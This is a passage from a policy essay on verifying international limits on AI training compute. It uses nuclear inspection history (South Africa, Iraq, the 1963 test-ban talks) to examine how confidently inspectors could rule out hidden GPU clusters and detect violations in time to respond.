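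After the announcement, South Africa invited the agency to every site linked to the program, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors reported examining many thousands of records and substantially reducing the discrepancy at the plant that had enriched uranium for the bombs. They judged it "reasonable to conclude" that this plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. They could not check everything, because nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, and officials had finished destroying most of its secret papers the day before de Klerk spoke. South Africa accepted an Additional Protocol in 2002, and the agency first drew the broader conclusion for the country in its statement for 2010, 17 years after the disclosure.

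### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors found no revived nuclear program in Iraq. The governments preparing for war did not believe them, but the inspectors were right. The Security Council had sent them back in November 2002, after a four-year absence, with the right to go anywhere without notice. The IAEA searched for nuclear work, and a separate UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Blix's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months.

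On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons program. They had also established that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on March 20. An American-led survey group then searched the country with full control of the territory and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

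Blix had been more cautious than ElBaradei. He reported no stockpiles but listed many unanswered questions, and asked for months more. Iraqi papers left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for, but Blix warned the Council not to conclude from this alone that the material existed. Iraq had destroyed much of its arsenal in secret in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove the weapons were gone. An owner who scrapped thousands of AI chips without paperwork would be in the same position when inspectors drew up a chip balance.

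The American view was partly reasonable. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and a government that starts out 90 percent sure that weapons are hidden should still be worried after one good search. The mistake was to treat the failure to find weapons as proof of how well Iraq had hidden them. An official who reasons this way sets d close to zero after seeing the result, so no search can change their mind. Governments could guard against this by writing down their estimate of d before inspectors start.

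### How confident a search could make anyone

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out actively concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They count detection as successful only when no facility above the threshold remains unknown. The best objection is that nuclear inspectors have never met so strict a standard. Inspectors might be unable to rule out a hidden cluster whether its probability was 1 percent or 40 percent, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how likely one would be after a well-run search. They also leave open whether combining methods could reveal smaller sites, and whether intelligence agencies have abilities that public research does not show. Still, this objection will do little to reassure a government that regards one hidden cluster of 50,000 H100s as a catastrophe.

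The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. *AI 2040* relies on years of searching and on better tools to reduce the doubt about covert projects. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the team calls it "very tractable" to improve its analysis and find more ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects. This is a judgment about future research, and the team's members disagreed among themselves about covert projects. The calculation above supports their optimism if new tools reach hiding places that old ones could not, but the doubt stays near its floor if the tools only repeat the old search more efficiently.

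In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the AI 2040 plan's claim that its verification would be "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites, because the tools for reopening those sites under monitoring are not ready.

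A shutdown would make some searches easier, because any large computing load would be suspicious. It would not help against a well-disguised site with its own power. It would also be so expensive that few governments would keep it up long enough for inspectors to complete several yearly searches.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. If a year brought 100 ambiguous tremors, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors picked at random, three visits would have a 27 percent chance of including at least one test,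 and seven would have a 53 percent chance. Governments would still have to judge whether 53 percent was enough. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that the same dispute will be worse for AI because each gain in assurance exposes more secrets. Even summary reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, and a rival could store the data and analyze it later with better AI. A government that fears this will restrict access. Domestic opponents of the agreement will then cite the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose still more. He mainly proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can verify what information the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that this would only slow the cycle, and that nobody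 knows whether it would work against a determined state.

His argument applies most to checks inside declared data centers. A search for hidden ones depends more on satellite images, sales records and insiders, which rival intelligence agencies pursue with or without an agreement. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, so a first round of access can make a second easier. But neither side in those treaties expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance. Daley concedes that a government leading in AI has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects even a short lead to bring lasting dominance.

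Who issues the finding also affects how much doubt governments will accept. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish the IAEA's checks on civilian programs from arms control treaties, in which the parties judge each other's compliance. Governments disbelieved the IAEA over Iraq, and they would find it harder to dismiss results that their own inspectors had helped produce. Daley's model is a jointly run secretariat that compares chip inventories with other monitoring and requests access when it finds a discrepancy.

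A government can at least make its choice explicit. If keeping the agreement costs it nothing when everyone complies, it should accept the agreement as long as:

probability of a hidden cluster < harm from an open race ÷ harm from being cheated

A 5 percent doubt is acceptable if being cheated would be ten times as harmful as racing openly, but even a 2 percent doubt is too much if it would be a hundred times as harmful. The formula cannot settle disagreements about the harms, but it shows that demanding certainty amounts to treating an open race as harmless.

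### Detection in time to respond

American officials faced this problem when the Senate considered the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, argued that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. The IAEA has a similar goal, which Panda describes as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material.

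Time is a bigger problem for AI than for missiles because a training run can finish within weeks. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding a given cluster in a year, spread evenly over the year, they have about a 5 percent chance of finding a cluster of 10,000 H100s during the 29 days it needs for a 10^25 FLOP run. If the same yearly chance applies during two years of construction, the chance of finding the site before the run ends rises to 76 percent. Inspectors would not have those two years to search for a site finished before the agreement began.

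A late discovery still has some value, because the other parties can impose penalties, demand access to the cluster or resume their own training. Daley objects that by then the violator has trained and copied the model, so the discovery "provides information, not a warning". He wants checks that run during training, rapid challenge procedures and penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or lost market access. AI 2040's *Plan A* contains a harsher regime, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's chips. Both responses depend on someone first finding the cluster.

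The other alternative to certainty is to accept hidden projects that are too small to matter. The AI Futures Project takes this view of the covert project in *AI 2040*, which has far less compute than the open ones. Such a project would also need factories, robots or weapons to turn a better model into power, and outsiders can see those being built. But a government with large declared data centers could train a model in secret and then run copies on those chips, and it could carry out cyberattacks without building new factories. As the threshold falls, a cluster too small to matter when inspectors sign their finding may matter a year or two later, so a finding of "none above 10,000" needs an expiry date.
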